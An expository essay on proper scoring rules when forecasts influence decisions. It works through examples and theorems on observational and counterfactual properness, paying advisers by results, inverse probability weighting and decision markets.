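Replacing the Brier score with another symmetric, strictly proper rule doesn't help in Example 7. Under a symmetric rule, a forecast of 0.5 gets the same score whether the campaign succeeds or fails, so its expected score is the same on both campaigns. It is the honest forecast for campaign 0. On campaign 1, the exaggerated forecast of 0.4 is closer to the true probability than 0.5 and on the same side of it, so every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events gives 0.4 a higher expected score. The exaggerated forecast for campaign 1 therefore scores higher in expectation than the honest one for campaign 0. Under the logarithmic score, for example,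 their expected scores are −0.612 and −0.693, respectively.

### Wrong about the tested campaign, right about the idle one

The Brier score is observationally but not counterfactually proper under the max rule, and it is neither in Example 7. Boeken and colleagues don't work through a case where it is counterfactually but not observationally proper, but their definitions allow one. An example is the rule we get by dropping the condition on F0, so that the firm runs campaign 1 whenever F1 is at least 0.4.

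The best reports still have F1 = 0.4 and an expected score of −0.21, but F0 can now take any value from 0 to 1. None of these reports is right about campaign 1, which the firm runs, so the Brier score is not observationally proper. It is counterfactually proper, because one of the best reports, (0.5, 0.4), is right about campaign 0. It is not strictly so, because (0.1, 0.4) is wrong about campaign 0 and has the same expected score.

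A firm could easily have such a rule, since many organisations adopt a new project if its forecast reaches a fixed minimum and otherwise carry on as before. The example doesn't depend on the exact success rates either, because under this rule the Brier score is counterfactually proper across all firms where campaign 1's true chance of success is below 0.4, whatever campaign 0's chance. If the best reports lead to campaign 1, F0 can take its true value. If they lead to campaign 0, F1 can take any value below 0.4, including the true one.

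However, the property is of little use to the firm. F0 affects neither the choice nor the score when campaign 1 runs, so the consultant has no incentive to get it right or wrong.

The strict version requires a much stranger decision rule. Suppose the firm runs campaign 1 only if F1 is at least 0.4 and F0 is exactly 0.5. Then (0.5, 0.4) is the single best report. Its forecast is correct for campaign 0, which does not run, but wrong for campaign 1, which does. The Brier score is therefore counterfactually strictly proper but not observationally proper relative to this model.

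The firm's decision rule here contains the true chance that campaign 0 succeeds, and a firm that already knows this chance does not need to ask for it. If another firm used the same rule but its campaign 0 succeeded with probability 0.6, the best report would still be (0.5, 0.4), which would now be wrong about both campaigns. It would score −0.21, while an honest report would score −0.24. The example is therefore consistent with the earlier argument that no score can be counterfactually strictly proper across firms with different success rates when the report determines the choice. It serves only to show that neither property implies the other.

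### Adding random choices

In Example 7, the firm never tests the forecast for the campaign it rejects. Testing both forecasts now and then does not necessarily restore honesty. In Example 8, Boeken and colleagues let the firm choose by a fair coin toss with probability 1/3 and follow the rule from Example 7 otherwise, so the campaign the rule favours runs with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6.

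If the consultant is honest, the rule favours campaign 0, and the expected score is

5/6 × (−0.25) + 1/6 × (−0.1875) ≈ −0.240.

If the consultant reports (0.4, 0.4), the rule favours campaign 1, and the expected score is

1/6 × (−0.26) + 5/6 × (−0.21) ≈ −0.218.

For the first term of the second sum, Boeken and colleagues enter −0.25, the score of a correct forecast for campaign 0. The term should be −0.26, the score of a forecast of 0.4 when the true chance is 0.5. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that lying improves the forecaster's score, since the sum rounds to −0.22 either way.

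The coin tosses affect F0. In Example 7, all values of F0 up to 0.4 were equally good. Now the firm sometimes tests F0, so the consultant moves it as close to 0.5 as the rule allows, and (0.4, 0.4) becomes the only best report. That report is wrong about both campaigns, and either can run, so the Brier score is not observationally proper. Counterfactual properness is trivial because the decision rule has full support.

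With the minimum at 0.4, the firm would have to toss the coin about 71 percent of the time before honesty became optimal. Even that wouldn't be enough under some other decision rules. Suppose the firm tosses the coin 90 percent of the time, and otherwise runs campaign 1 if F1 is at least 0.26. The honest report has an expected score of about −0.222, and (0.5, 0.26) has one of about −0.216. The lie about campaign 1 is so small that it barely lowers the expected score on that campaign, but it raises the chance of being scored on campaign 1, the easier prediction, from 45 to 55 percent. Random choice can restore honesty if the principal also reweights the score, but not by itself.

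### For every score, a decision rule that defeats it

Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues extends these failures to other scoring rules. Write S̄(R, P) for the expected score of a forecast R when the true distribution is P, so that S̄(P, P) is the expected score of a correct forecast. Take an ordinary scoring rule and apply it to the forecast for the action taken. Suppose there are two outcome distributions, P0 and P1, and a wrong forecast R of P1, such that

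S̄(P0, P0) < S̄(R, P1) < S̄(P1, P1).

Then the score is not observationally proper relative to the class of all forecast-invariant models in which the report determines the action, nor relative to the class of all those in which every action keeps a positive probability.

The condition requires a wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict to score higher than a correct forecast of one that is hard to predict. In the two-action example, P0 gives success a probability of 0.5, P1 gives it 0.25, and R gives it 0.4. The expected score is −0.25 for correctly forecasting P0, −0.21 for forecasting R when P1 is true, and −0.1875 for correctly forecasting P1.

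For deterministic rules, the proof is a simplified version of Example 7. Let the outcome follow P1 under campaign 1 and P0 under campaign 0, and let the firm run campaign 1 only if the forecast for it is exactly R. The correct report gives P1 for campaign 1, so the firm runs campaign 0 and the consultant earns S̄(P0, P0). If the consultant replaces P1 with R and changes nothing else, the firm runs campaign 1 and the consultant earns S̄(R, P1), which is greater than S̄(P0, P0).

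Boeken and colleagues end this half of the proof after comparing the lie only with the fully correct report. This shows that the correct report is not optimal. But observational properness is a weaker requirement, since a report that is wrong about the idle campaign can still be observationally correct, so the lie must also be compared with such reports. Any report that leads to campaign 1 must give R for it, which is wrong. Every observationally correct report therefore leads to campaign 0 and gives P0 for it, so it earns S̄(P0, P0), which is less than the lie earns.

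The full-support half doesn't need this step, because only the correct report is observationally correct when every action can occur. Here the firm follows the same rule half the time and otherwise draws a campaign from a fixed lottery. The lie pays if the lottery's probability for campaign 1 is less than

[S̄(R, P1) − S̄(P0, P0)] / [S̄(P1, P1) − S̄(R, P1)].

In the two-action example this ratio is 0.04/0.0225, or about 1.8, so any lottery will do.

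For yes-or-no outcomes, every strictly proper score meets the condition of the theorem. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast when the true probability is p, which is minus the entropy. The expected score of a fixed report r is p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0), and this is a straight line in p. Now let p = λa + (1 − λ)b be a mixture of two different probabilities a and b, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Because the line is straight,

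G(p) = λS̄(p, a) + (1 − λ)S̄(p, b) < λG(a) + (1 − λ)G(b).

The inequality holds because the score is strictly proper and p is the wrong report when the truth is a or b. This makes G strictly convex.

A strictly convex function cannot be constant, so some probabilities p0 and p1, both strictly between 0 and 1, satisfy G(p0) < G(p1). The line for a report r touches the curve G at r and lies below it everywhere else. As r moves towards p1, the line's height at p1 rises towards G(p1), because the slopes of a convex function stay bounded near any point strictly between 0 and 1. When the true probability is p1, a report close enough to p1, but not equal to it, therefore has an expected score strictly between G(p0) and G(p1).

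In his talk, Boeken paraphrases the condition as a "non-trivial entropy gap", meaning that some distributions are easier to forecast than others. This is slightly broader than the printed condition. For example, a score that gives 1 point if the forecast was on the right side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with 0.5 counting as a forecast of success, is proper but not strictly proper. It has an entropy gap, because a correct forecast scores 0.9 on average when the true chance is 0.9 and only 0.5 when it is 0.5. But when the true chance is 0.9, a wrong forecast scores either 0.9 or 0.1 on average, and neither number lies strictly between the two correct forecasts' scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The deterministic proof still works for this score because it never uses the second inequality. If the firm runs the 0.9 campaign only on a forecast of exactly 0.8, the consultant scores 0.9 on average by reporting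 0.8, while every observationally correct report scores 0.5.

An earlier result is similar in form but concerns a single unconditional forecast. For any strictly proper score and any forecast p* that gives every outcome a positive probability, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, construct a case where the forecast influences the outcome, p* is the only correct forecast, and another forecast gets a higher expected score. A forecast p makes the true probability (1 − α)p + αp*, which is close to p when α is small. If p* is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.86. Its expected Brier score is about −0.122, compared with −0.25 for the correct forecast.

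Conditioning on the action removes this direct influence. But the report still influences the action, and Theorem 2 shows that this is enough to make an incorrect forecast optimal.

### When the decision rule is known

In a comment on the related blog post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a coauthor of the post explains that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some function describing how the world reacts makes a dishonest prediction optimal. In Theorem 2, the decision rule is likewise chosen after the score, in order to defeat it. This doesn't imply that every decision rule defeats every score.

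Boeken and colleagues present the theorem as showing that non-constant proper scoring rules don't exist "in general performative settings". The word "general" matters because one bad decision rule in a class is enough to make a score fail for that class and any larger one. A principal who knows how she will decide can work with a smaller class, in which the outcome distributions vary but the decision rule is the same in every model. The theorem doesn't apply to this class, because its proof chooses the decision rule based on the score.

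Under the max rule, for instance, the Brier score is observationally strictly proper for any two positive success rates. In Example 7, despite the minimum, the tested forecast is also correct in every best report if campaign 1's true chance of success is at least 0.4. The consultant can then report that chance truthfully and still get campaign 1 chosen by keeping F0 low. Getting campaign 0 chosen doesn't require exaggerating its chance either, since the firm runs it whenever F1 is below 0.4.

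The same reasoning applies to any deterministic rule with finitely many actions. If the adviser can get each available action chosen while forecasting it truthfully, a strictly proper score is observationally strictly proper, because a false forecast of the chosen action always scores lower than a true one. A firm that knows roughly what range the success rates fall in can check whether its decision rule meets this condition. Meeting it only ensures a truthful forecast for the action taken, so the adviser may still misreport the others to influence which action the firm chooses.

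## Paying the adviser by the result of the decision

The firm can remove the consultant's temptation to steer towards the easier prediction by tying the consultant's pay to how well the campaign does.

### The utility score

Write U(a, y) for the principal's utility if she takes action a and the outcome is y. After hearing a report F, she takes the action with the highest expected utility according to F. The utility score pays the adviser whatever utility she ends up with:

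S(F, a, y) = U(a, y).

If a success is worth 1 to the firm and a failure 0, choosing this way is the same as following the max rule. The consultant then receives 1 if the campaign succeeds and 0 if it fails. Every report with F0 > F1 leads to campaign 0 and has an expected score of 0.5, whether it is (0.5, 0.25), (0.9, 0.1) or (0.02, 0.01). Every report with F1 > F0 leads to campaign 1 and has an expected score of 0.25. Steering the firm towards campaign 1 therefore lowers the consultant's expected score by 0.25, whereas under the Brier score it raised it by 0.0625.

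Boeken and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that the utility score is proper if the principal chooses in this way and the outcomes are forecast-invariant. Whatever the adviser reports, the expected score is the true expected utility of the action the principal then takes, so it can't exceed that of the best action. A correct forecast leads the principal to the best action, so it achieves this maximum. Because this forecast is correct about every action, the score is both observationally and counterfactually proper.

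Paying by the result is not strictly proper in either the observational or the counterfactual sense, because the consultant can get the highest expected score just by ranking the campaigns correctly. The report (0.9, 0.25) gets that score but is wrong about the campaign the firm runs, and (0.5, 0.1) gets it too but is wrong about the idle one.

Statisticians use the same construction for events that no decision can influence. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes how to score a forecast by the result of the action that would be best if the forecast were true. Suppose the action is to guess whether an event will happen, and the forecaster gets a point when the guess is right. The best guess is "yes" for forecasts of at least 50 percent. The resulting score is proper, but forecasts of 60 and 90 percent always earn the same score. Brehmer and Gneiting also use the construction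 to repair improper rules. Under the absolute error |f − y|, for example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60 percent chance does best to report 100 percent. If the scorer replaces every forecast with the best report for someone who believes it, forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating.

When decisions do influence outcomes, the properness of the utility score depends on how the principal chooses. For the firm that runs campaign 1 only if F0 is at most 0.4 and F1 is at least 0.4, suppose the success rates are 0.3 for campaign 0 and 0.35 for campaign 1. An honest report leads to campaign 0 and an expected score of 0.3. The report (0.3, 0.4) leads to campaign 1 and an expected score of 0.35, so the consultant exaggerates and the utility score is not observationally proper. The firm benefits from the exaggeration, because under its rule an honest report would have led it to run the worse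 campaign.

Boeken and colleagues therefore treat the adviser's honesty and the principal's interest as separate questions. They call a scoring rule incentive compatible with U if the reports that maximise the adviser's expected score are exactly those that maximise the principal's expected utility. The utility score has this property under any decision rule, including random ones, because the adviser's expected score is then equal to the principal's expected utility.

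### Adding a reward for accuracy

A consultant on the utility score can recommend the right campaign with the report (0.02, 0.01), which is useless for planning a budget. To get an accurate forecast as well, the firm can add a Brier term with weight w. If f is the forecast for the campaign that it runs, the consultant receives

y + w[1 − (f − y)²].

The term in square brackets lies between 0 and 1. An honest report has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.75w, and the best report that leads to campaign 1 has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.8125w. The honest report scores 0.25 more because it leads to the better campaign, but 0.0625w less because that campaign's result is harder to predict. It therefore has the higher expected score as long as w is below 4. At w = 4 both expected scores are 3.5, and at w = 5 the honest report's is 4.25, while the other's is 4.3125.

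For any positive weight below 4, the best reports have F0 = 0.5 and any F1 that still leads to campaign 0. In this model, the rule is both observationally strictly proper and counterfactually proper, which the Brier score alone is not.

Theorem 4 of Boeken and colleagues gives a general version. Let U and a strictly proper score S′ both lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. Then U + ΔS′ is proper and observationally strictly proper. An adviser who steers the principal to a worse action loses more than Δ in expected utility and can gain at most Δ from the ΔS′ term, so every optimal report leads to the best action. Of the reports that lead to it, only those with a correct forecast for that action maximise expected S′. The proof only requires the best action to beat each of the others by more than Δ, so two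 inferior actions can be equally good.

In the two-action example the gap is 0.25, so the theorem allows any weight below 0.25, although weights up to 4 work. The theorem's bound is lower because it must also hold for a score S′ that is a full point higher on the worse action, whereas the Brier term is only a sixteenth of a point higher on campaign 1.

The theorem also mistakenly states that the combined rule is incentive compatible with U. By the paper's definition, the reports that maximise the consultant's score would have to be the same as those that maximise the firm's utility. But every report with F0 > F1 maximises the firm's utility, and only those that also have F0 = 0.5 maximise the consultant's score. In their proof, Boeken and colleagues assume that any report other than a given utility-maximising one leads to a worse action, which overlooks reports that lead to the same action.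 A strictly proper added term only guarantees that every report that maximises the consultant's score also maximises the firm's utility. This is all the firm needs, since the consultant's best reports then lead to the best campaign. A caption in the paper's appendix explains incentive compatibility in this weaker sense, which would be the better definition.

### Why the firm needs to know a gap

The firm has to announce w before it hears the report, and it can't calculate the limit of 4 without knowing the success rates. For success rates p0 > p1, the honest report beats the best steering report by

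(p0 − p1)[1 − w(1 − p0 − p1)].

If the firm knows only that the rates differ by at least 0.25, the worst case is rates of 0.25 and 0, and w must be below 4/3. If w is at most 1, the expression is positive for every pair of different rates. A firm that cares only about success or failure can therefore use a weight of 1 without knowing how much the rates differ.

With more than two outcomes, this no longer works. Suppose a campaign can return 0, ½ or 1. The safe campaign returns ½ for certain, while the bold one returns 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is higher by 0.01. If we extend the Brier term to three outcomes as 1 minus half the sum of the squared errors, a correct forecast has an expected score of 1 on the safe campaign and about 0.75 on the bold one. Honest reporting is then optimal only if w is below about 0.04. If the bold campaign were better by only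 0.001, w would have to be below about 0.004, so no positive w works for every possible difference in expected return.

Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal can assume a gap in expected utility when the choice concerns a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. But high stakes alone don't guarantee a gap. The bold campaign here returns either everything or nothing, yet its expected utility is within 0.01 of the safe campaign's.

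But a wrong guess about the gap does limited damage. S′ lies between 0 and 1, so an adviser gains at most w from an easier prediction and will not steer if doing so lowers the principal's expected utility by more than w. A firm that sets w at 0.02 can lose at most 0.02 in expected utility through steering.

### What an adviser will reveal without a gap

The three-outcome example is an instance of a general limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove this limit in *Decision Scoring Rules* for a slightly different set-up, where an expert recommends one action and forecasts its outcome, and the principal always follows the recommendation. They call a payment rule proper if, whatever the expert believes, an honest recommendation with an honest forecast has the highest expected payment. The expert makes no forecast for the other actions, so counterfactual correctness doesn't arise.

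They show that, apart from the recommendation, such a rule can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal only the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose the bold campaign instead returned 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that it had the same expected utility as the safe one. If an honest expert earned more by recommending the safe campaign, they would still recommend it if the bold campaign's chance of returning 1 rose very slightly above one half. The bold campaign would then be better, but the expected payment for an honest report on it would hardly have changed. If the expert earned more on the bold campaign, a slight fall in its chance of returning 1 would cause the opposite mistake. Honest reports on campaigns with equal expected utility must therefore earn the same amount, K.

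Next, suppose the expert recommends the safe campaign but reports that all three returns are equally likely. The reported distribution also has a mean of ½, and it is a mixture of the safe campaign, with weight 1/3, and the bold one, with weight 2/3. The expected payment for this report is

- K if the report is true;
- at most K if the truth is the safe campaign, because honesty earns K there;
- at most K if the truth is the bold campaign, for the same reason.

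The expected payment for a fixed report is linear in the true distribution, so the first amount is the weighted average of the other two. The other two must then both equal K, and the expert loses no expected payment by giving the false report. The same holds for any false forecast with the correct expected utility, as long as the forecast gives every possible outcome a positive probability and the expected utility is neither the minimum nor the maximum.

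For a campaign that can only succeed or fail, the expected utility is the success rate, which determines the whole distribution. This is why a weight of 1 is safe in the two-action example, whatever the gap.

Theorem 4 elicits the full distribution for the chosen action, which is more than this limit seems to allow. The two results are consistent, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer require honesty for all beliefs, including those under which two actions are equally good or nearly so, and their argument depends on those cases, which Theorem 4 rules out by assuming a gap. They also remark that their limit would not apply to an expert who used a second score only to break ties in the first. The principal could use utility as the first score and accuracy as the second. With a known gap, the principal can do something similar with ordinary money, by keeping the whole range of the accuracy payment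 smaller than the smallest difference in utility.

The principal can always reward accuracy about things that her decision doesn't affect. Suppose the firm has commissioned a market survey and keeps the result from the consultant. It can pay the consultant a share of the campaign's returns plus a Brier score for a forecast of the survey result, and the consultant will be honest about both the campaign and the survey.

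### Shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer also determine what form a proper rule must take, leaving aside degenerate cases. Let m be the expected utility that the expert reports for the recommended action, and u the utility that the principal actually gets. Without private evidence such as the survey, every proper rule has the form

G(m) + g(m)(u − m),

where G is a convex function and g(m) is its slope at m, which must never be negative. As with an ordinary proper score, the expected payment for a report m follows the line that touches G at m, so an expert can do no better than report the true expected utility μ and earn G(μ). Since G never falls, the expert also has no reason to recommend an action with a lower μ. If the slope is positive, a worse recommendation costs the expert money, and if G is strictly convex, so does a wrong m.

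The expert in effect holds g(m) shares in the principal's project, each paying 1 per unit of utility. Under the utility score, the expert gets one share for free. A firm can instead give its consultant a hundredth of a share, because scaling down the payment doesn't change which report maximizes the expected payment. But any outside interests the consultant has then carry more relative weight.

The combined payment in the two-action example also has this form. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and multiplying out gives

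y + w[1 − (f − y)²] = w(1 − f²) + (1 − w + 2wf)y.

With w = 1, the consultant gets a fixed fee of 1 and buys 2f shares for a total of f². The next share costs f, so the price rises from 0 towards 1 as the consultant buys more. A consultant who believes that the campaign will succeed with probability 0.5 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.5, which reveals that belief. The firm has to offer the same price schedule for every campaign, since a discount on one campaign would give the consultant a reason to recommend it.

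If w is greater than 1, the number of shares is negative for low forecasts, so the consultant profits from failure. With w = 2, this happens for forecasts below 0.25. For success rates of 0.2 and 0.05, the best report that leads to the worse campaign then earns 1.955, while an honest report earns 1.88. The Brier score alone corresponds to 2f − 1 shares, so a consultant who steers the firm to campaign 1 with a forecast of 0.25 holds minus half a share. Adding the logarithmic score to the utility score, however small its weight, creates negative positions for forecasts close enough to zero. Theorem 4 excludes the logarithmic score because it has no lower bound.

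Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when a principal consults several experts, no expert should be able to bet against the project by selling shares short. They also find that she can't pay experts according to how far their reports change her beliefs, as a prediction market does. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility must earn an expert the same amount, even if one changes the principal's decision and the other changes nothing.

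These conclusions apply if the other experts' reports don't determine what the remaining expert might say about the best action. If one expert's recommendation settles the choice, the principal can pay another by the Brier score. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, Expert 1 sometimes knows which action is best, and Expert 2 knows the outcome distribution of every action. When Expert 1 makes a recommendation, the principal follows it, pays Expert 1 in proportion to her own utility and pays Expert 2 for the accuracy of the forecast, which can't affect the choice. When Expert 1 makes no recommendation, Expert 2 chooses the action, so the principal has to pay by a proper decision scoring rule again.

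### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far, the consultant has cared only about the firm's payment. Boutilier's weather forecaster also gets a kickback if the mayor rents the banquet hall. Boutilier calls the mayor's payment a compensation rule and calls the sum of the payment and the kickback the net score. His remedy is to subtract the kickback from a proper score, and every proper compensation rule has this form (Theorem 5). The compensation rule is strictly proper if and only if the underlying score is.

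One such rule pays the forecaster his gain from the decision he would like best, given his report, minus his gain from the decision the mayor makes. If the kickback is worth 0.01, she pays him 0.01 when she holds the ceremony in the park and nothing when she rents the hall, so he ends up with 0.01 either way. In general, his net score under this rule is a utility score based on his utility instead of hers, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

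The forecaster must also be willing to take part. Boutilier distinguishes two conditions:

- Under weak participation, an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment.
- Under strong participation, he never expects to end up worse off than if he had stayed silent and the mayor had made his favourite decision anyway.

The rule that tops him up to 0.01 is the cheapest proper rule that satisfies strong participation. If the mayor wants a strict incentive, she can pay the Brier score minus the kickback. She then has to add a constant of 0.26 to satisfy either condition, because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score can be as low as −0.25. She doesn't have to disclose her threshold for renting the hall; she only has to promise to deduct whatever he gains from her decision.

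If she doesn't know the exact size of the kickback, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier shows that the damage is limited. Suppose she knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.01, and deducts the midpoint. The forecaster can then gain at most 0.01 by misreporting. Under the Brier score, misreporting by e lowers his expected score by e², so he won't misreport by more than 0.1. The misreport changes her decision only if his true forecast is within 0.1 of her threshold, where the two venues are nearly equally good for her.

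The same subtraction works for the firm, although its decision affects the outcome. Suppose the firm pays the utility score, and the consultant also earns 0.3 from a supplier if campaign 1 runs. The consultant then earns 0.5 on average by reporting honestly and 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 by steering. The firm can deduct 0.3 whenever it runs campaign 1. If it doesn't know the exact amount, it can increase the consultant's share instead. If it pays c times the utility score, steering lowers the consultant's expected payment from the firm by 0.25c, which is more than the supplier's 0.3 when c is above 1.2. To choose c, the firm needs an upper limit on the outside payment and, again, a lower limit on the gap between the campaigns.

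## Choosing at random and reweighting the score

If the firm gives the consultant a share of the results plus a bonus for accuracy, the consultant will forecast truthfully for the campaign the firm runs. The consultant still has no strict incentive to be right about the other campaign, because the firm never tests that forecast. For either forecast to be open to testing, the firm has to choose at random, giving each campaign a positive probability whatever the consultant reports. It also has to divide the score by the probability it gave to the campaign it runs. In Example 8, the firm chose at random without this adjustment, and the consultant gained by dishonestly reporting (0.4, 0.4).

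Write D0 and D1 for the probabilities with which the firm runs the two campaigns after hearing the report. They may depend on the report in any way, but neither may be zero. If the firm runs campaign a and the result is y, the consultant receives

−(Fa − y)² / Da.

In the expected score, each probability appears once as the chance that the campaign runs and once as the divisor:

D0 × [−(F0 − 0.5)² − 0.25] / D0 + D1 × [−(F1 − 0.25)² − 0.1875] / D1.

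The probabilities cancel, which leaves

−(F0 − 0.5)² − 0.25 − (F1 − 0.25)² − 0.1875.

The consultant can still influence which campaign is more likely to run, but doing so no longer raises the expected score. If a report doubles the chance that the easier-to-predict campaign runs, it also halves the score for that prediction. Both entropies therefore have full weight in the expected score whatever the consultant reports, and only the report (0.5, 0.25) reaches the maximum of −0.4375.

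In Example 8, the firm multiplies the score by 1.2 if the favoured campaign runs and by 6 if the other one does. Reporting (0.4, 0.4) then lowers the expected score from −0.4375 to −0.47 instead of raising it.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, introduced this method in 2011 for markets with many traders. For a single forecaster, Theorem 9 of Boeken and colleagues shows that dividing a strictly proper score by the probability of the action taken makes the score strictly proper for the whole conditional forecast, if every action keeps a positive probability and outcomes are forecast-invariant. Forecast-invariance matters because the entropies would otherwise change with the report. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting and also use it to correct for confounding.

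*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students who know which question she is likely to pick will neglect the others. But if she might pick any question and gives more weight to the ones she rarely picks, a student's expected grade is the same as if she had marked everything.

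### The price of a small probability

Suppose the firm runs the campaign with the higher forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. After an honest report, the chance of running the worse campaign lowers the firm's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875. When the firm runs the campaign with the lower forecast, it multiplies the consultant's score by 20. An honest consultant scores about −0.26 if campaign 0 runs, −1.25 if campaign 1 runs and fails, and −11.25 if campaign 1 runs and succeeds.

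The firm can make the worse campaign rarer, but the consultant's score then varies more:

| Probability of the worse campaign | Multiplier for its score | Firm's chance of success | Standard deviation of an honest consultant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.4875 | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.4975 | 2.84 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.49975 | 9.05 |

The honest consultant's expected score is −0.4375 in every row, so someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent between the rows. Chen and colleagues assume that experts are risk-neutral in this sense. In 2014 they defended the assumption as reasonable when rewards are small, but with a multiplier of 1,000, some rewards or penalties are not small.

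If the firm doesn't want to charge the consultant for a bad score, it can add 1 to the Brier score before dividing by the probability. If that probability is 0.05, an honest consultant earns about 1.56 on average, but the firm must be able to pay up to 20. The firm can scale all payments down, but this weakens the consultant's incentives. If it multiplies every payment by 0.05, an error of 0.1 in either forecast costs the consultant only 0.0005 on average, instead of 0.01.

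The method breaks down abruptly when a campaign's probability of running reaches zero. Under the threshold rule from Example 7, reporting (0.4, 0.4) leaves the consultant 0.0325 worse off as long as the campaign the rule doesn't favour has some chance of running, however small. If the firm always runs the favoured campaign, it divides the score by 1, which leaves the plain Brier score, and the same report leaves the consultant 0.04 better off. The result changes because a campaign's bracket counts in full at any positive probability and drops out at zero. Boeken and colleagues plot both cases in their Example 10, where the weighted score is strictly proper with random choice, and neither observationally nor counterfactually proper without it.

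### Which decision rules allow a strict incentive

A single adviser can have a strict incentive to be honest about everything even if the decision rule sometimes gives an action no chance. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give an example in which the firm chooses campaigns in proportion to their forecasts. After an honest report, it runs campaign 0 with probability 2/3 and campaign 1 with probability 1/3. It pays the consultant

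2(F0 + F1)y − F0² − F1².

In the two-action example, the expected payment is 0.3125 − (F0 − 0.5)² − (F1 − 0.25)², so only the honest report maximizes it. The payment always lies between −2 and 2, even though the probability of choosing a campaign falls to zero as its forecast does. But the firm sometimes chooses the worse campaign, so its chance of success is only about 0.417, compared with 0.5 if it always chose the better one.

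This payment is a special case of another weighted score, which pays −F0² − F1², plus 2Fa/Da if campaign a runs and succeeds. When Da is proportional to Fa, the ratio Fa/Da stays bounded even as Da approaches zero.

Chen and Kash characterise all proper scores for every decision rule. The reasoning rests on convexity, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) generalises it to also cover ordinary scoring rules and auction-like mechanisms with a single participant. In the general form, an agent with private information t reports t′, and the expected reward for any fixed report is an affine function of t (a linear function plus a constant). In the consultant's case, t is the pair of true success rates, so the expected score of a fixed report is a plane above the square of possible pairs.

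Let G again be the expected score of an honest report. Each report now has a plane that touches G, instead of the line it had for a single probability. A score is proper exactly when G is convex and each report's plane touches G at the point where that report is true and is never above G. The incentive to report honestly is strict if each plane touches G only at that point, which makes G strictly convex.

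Decisions add one condition. If a report gives campaign 1 no chance of running, campaign 1's true success rate cannot affect the expected score, so the plane for that report must be level in that direction. Under the max rule, for example, G can be the larger of p0² and p1². Wherever p0 is larger, G doesn't change with p1, so it can't be strictly convex. The resulting payment is 2Fa·y − Fa², which Othman and Sandholm had already found. This payment equals the campaign's result plus a Brier bonus with weight 1, minus a fixed fee of 1. For the proportional rule, G is p0² + p1², which is strictly convex and is level in the direction of p1 only where p1 is zero.

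Chen and Kash conclude that every decision rule with full support has a strictly proper score. A rule has no such score if two reports lead to the same probabilities and differ only in their forecasts for actions that those probabilities rule out. This condition excludes the max rule and the threshold rules of Examples 7 and 8 without their random element. The proportional rule is not excluded, because it gives a campaign no chance only when the forecast for that campaign is zero. In 2014, Chen and colleagues showed that such exceptions are rare. If a rule gives a single expert a strict incentive, then any report that rules out an action has another report arbitrarily close to it that gives every action a chance.

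Chen and Kash construct quasi-strictly proper scores for any deterministic rule that picks the action whose forecast has the highest value under some strictly convex function. One such rule picks the action whose forecast is furthest from 0.5, though few principals would want to choose that way. The ordinary Brier score works under this rule because an honest report already leads to the action whose outcome is easiest to predict.

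### Decision markets with many traders

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, suggested running one prediction market for each action and cancelling the trades in every market whose action is not taken. Traders still have an incentive, identified by Othman and Sandholm, to get an action chosen because they have improved its forecast. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market probability of being profitable. The market probabilities are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

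An honest correction leads the company to invest in wind and earns the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to gain 2/9. This example uses the quadratic score, which for two outcomes penalizes an error twice as much as the Brier score does.

Random choice doesn't solve this problem by itself, even with a score that is strictly proper for one expert. Chen and Kash return to the proportional rule and suppose that the market forecast is (0.8, 0.7), which a trader believes is exactly right. The trader would do best to change it to (0.75, 0.75). The trader loses 0.005 for inaccuracy but lowers the expected score of the old forecast, which the market subtracts from the trader's own, by 0.01. That score is higher if the campaign succeeds, and the change makes success less likely by giving the worse campaign a greater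 chance of running. The next trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change the forecast back, so the market settles on a forecast that does not show which campaign is better.

The weighted score removes both incentives. After the market closes, the company sets each action's probability from the final forecast and divides every trader's net score by the probability of the action it takes. A trader's expected gain is then the sum of the improvements in all the forecasts, regardless of which action becomes more likely. In the energy example, correcting the forecast for solar gives an expected gain of 2/9. Adding the false claim about wind reduces the expected gain by 0.32, leaving an expected loss of about 0.10.

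The market version of Chen and colleagues' method already lets the probabilities depend on the final forecast, although Boeken and colleagues describe the method as one for probabilities that do not depend on the forecast. This works because the company divides the score by the probabilities it actually uses.

For markets, full support is necessary and sufficient for a strict incentive of this kind. The proportional rule is no longer an exception, because another trader may set the final forecast. In the payment 2Fa/Da, Fa is then one trader's forecast while Da depends on someone else's, so Fa and Da need not shrink together. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a risk-neutral trader, any market with a strict incentive and a differentiable score is equivalent to a set of ordinary prediction markets whose questions all get answers.

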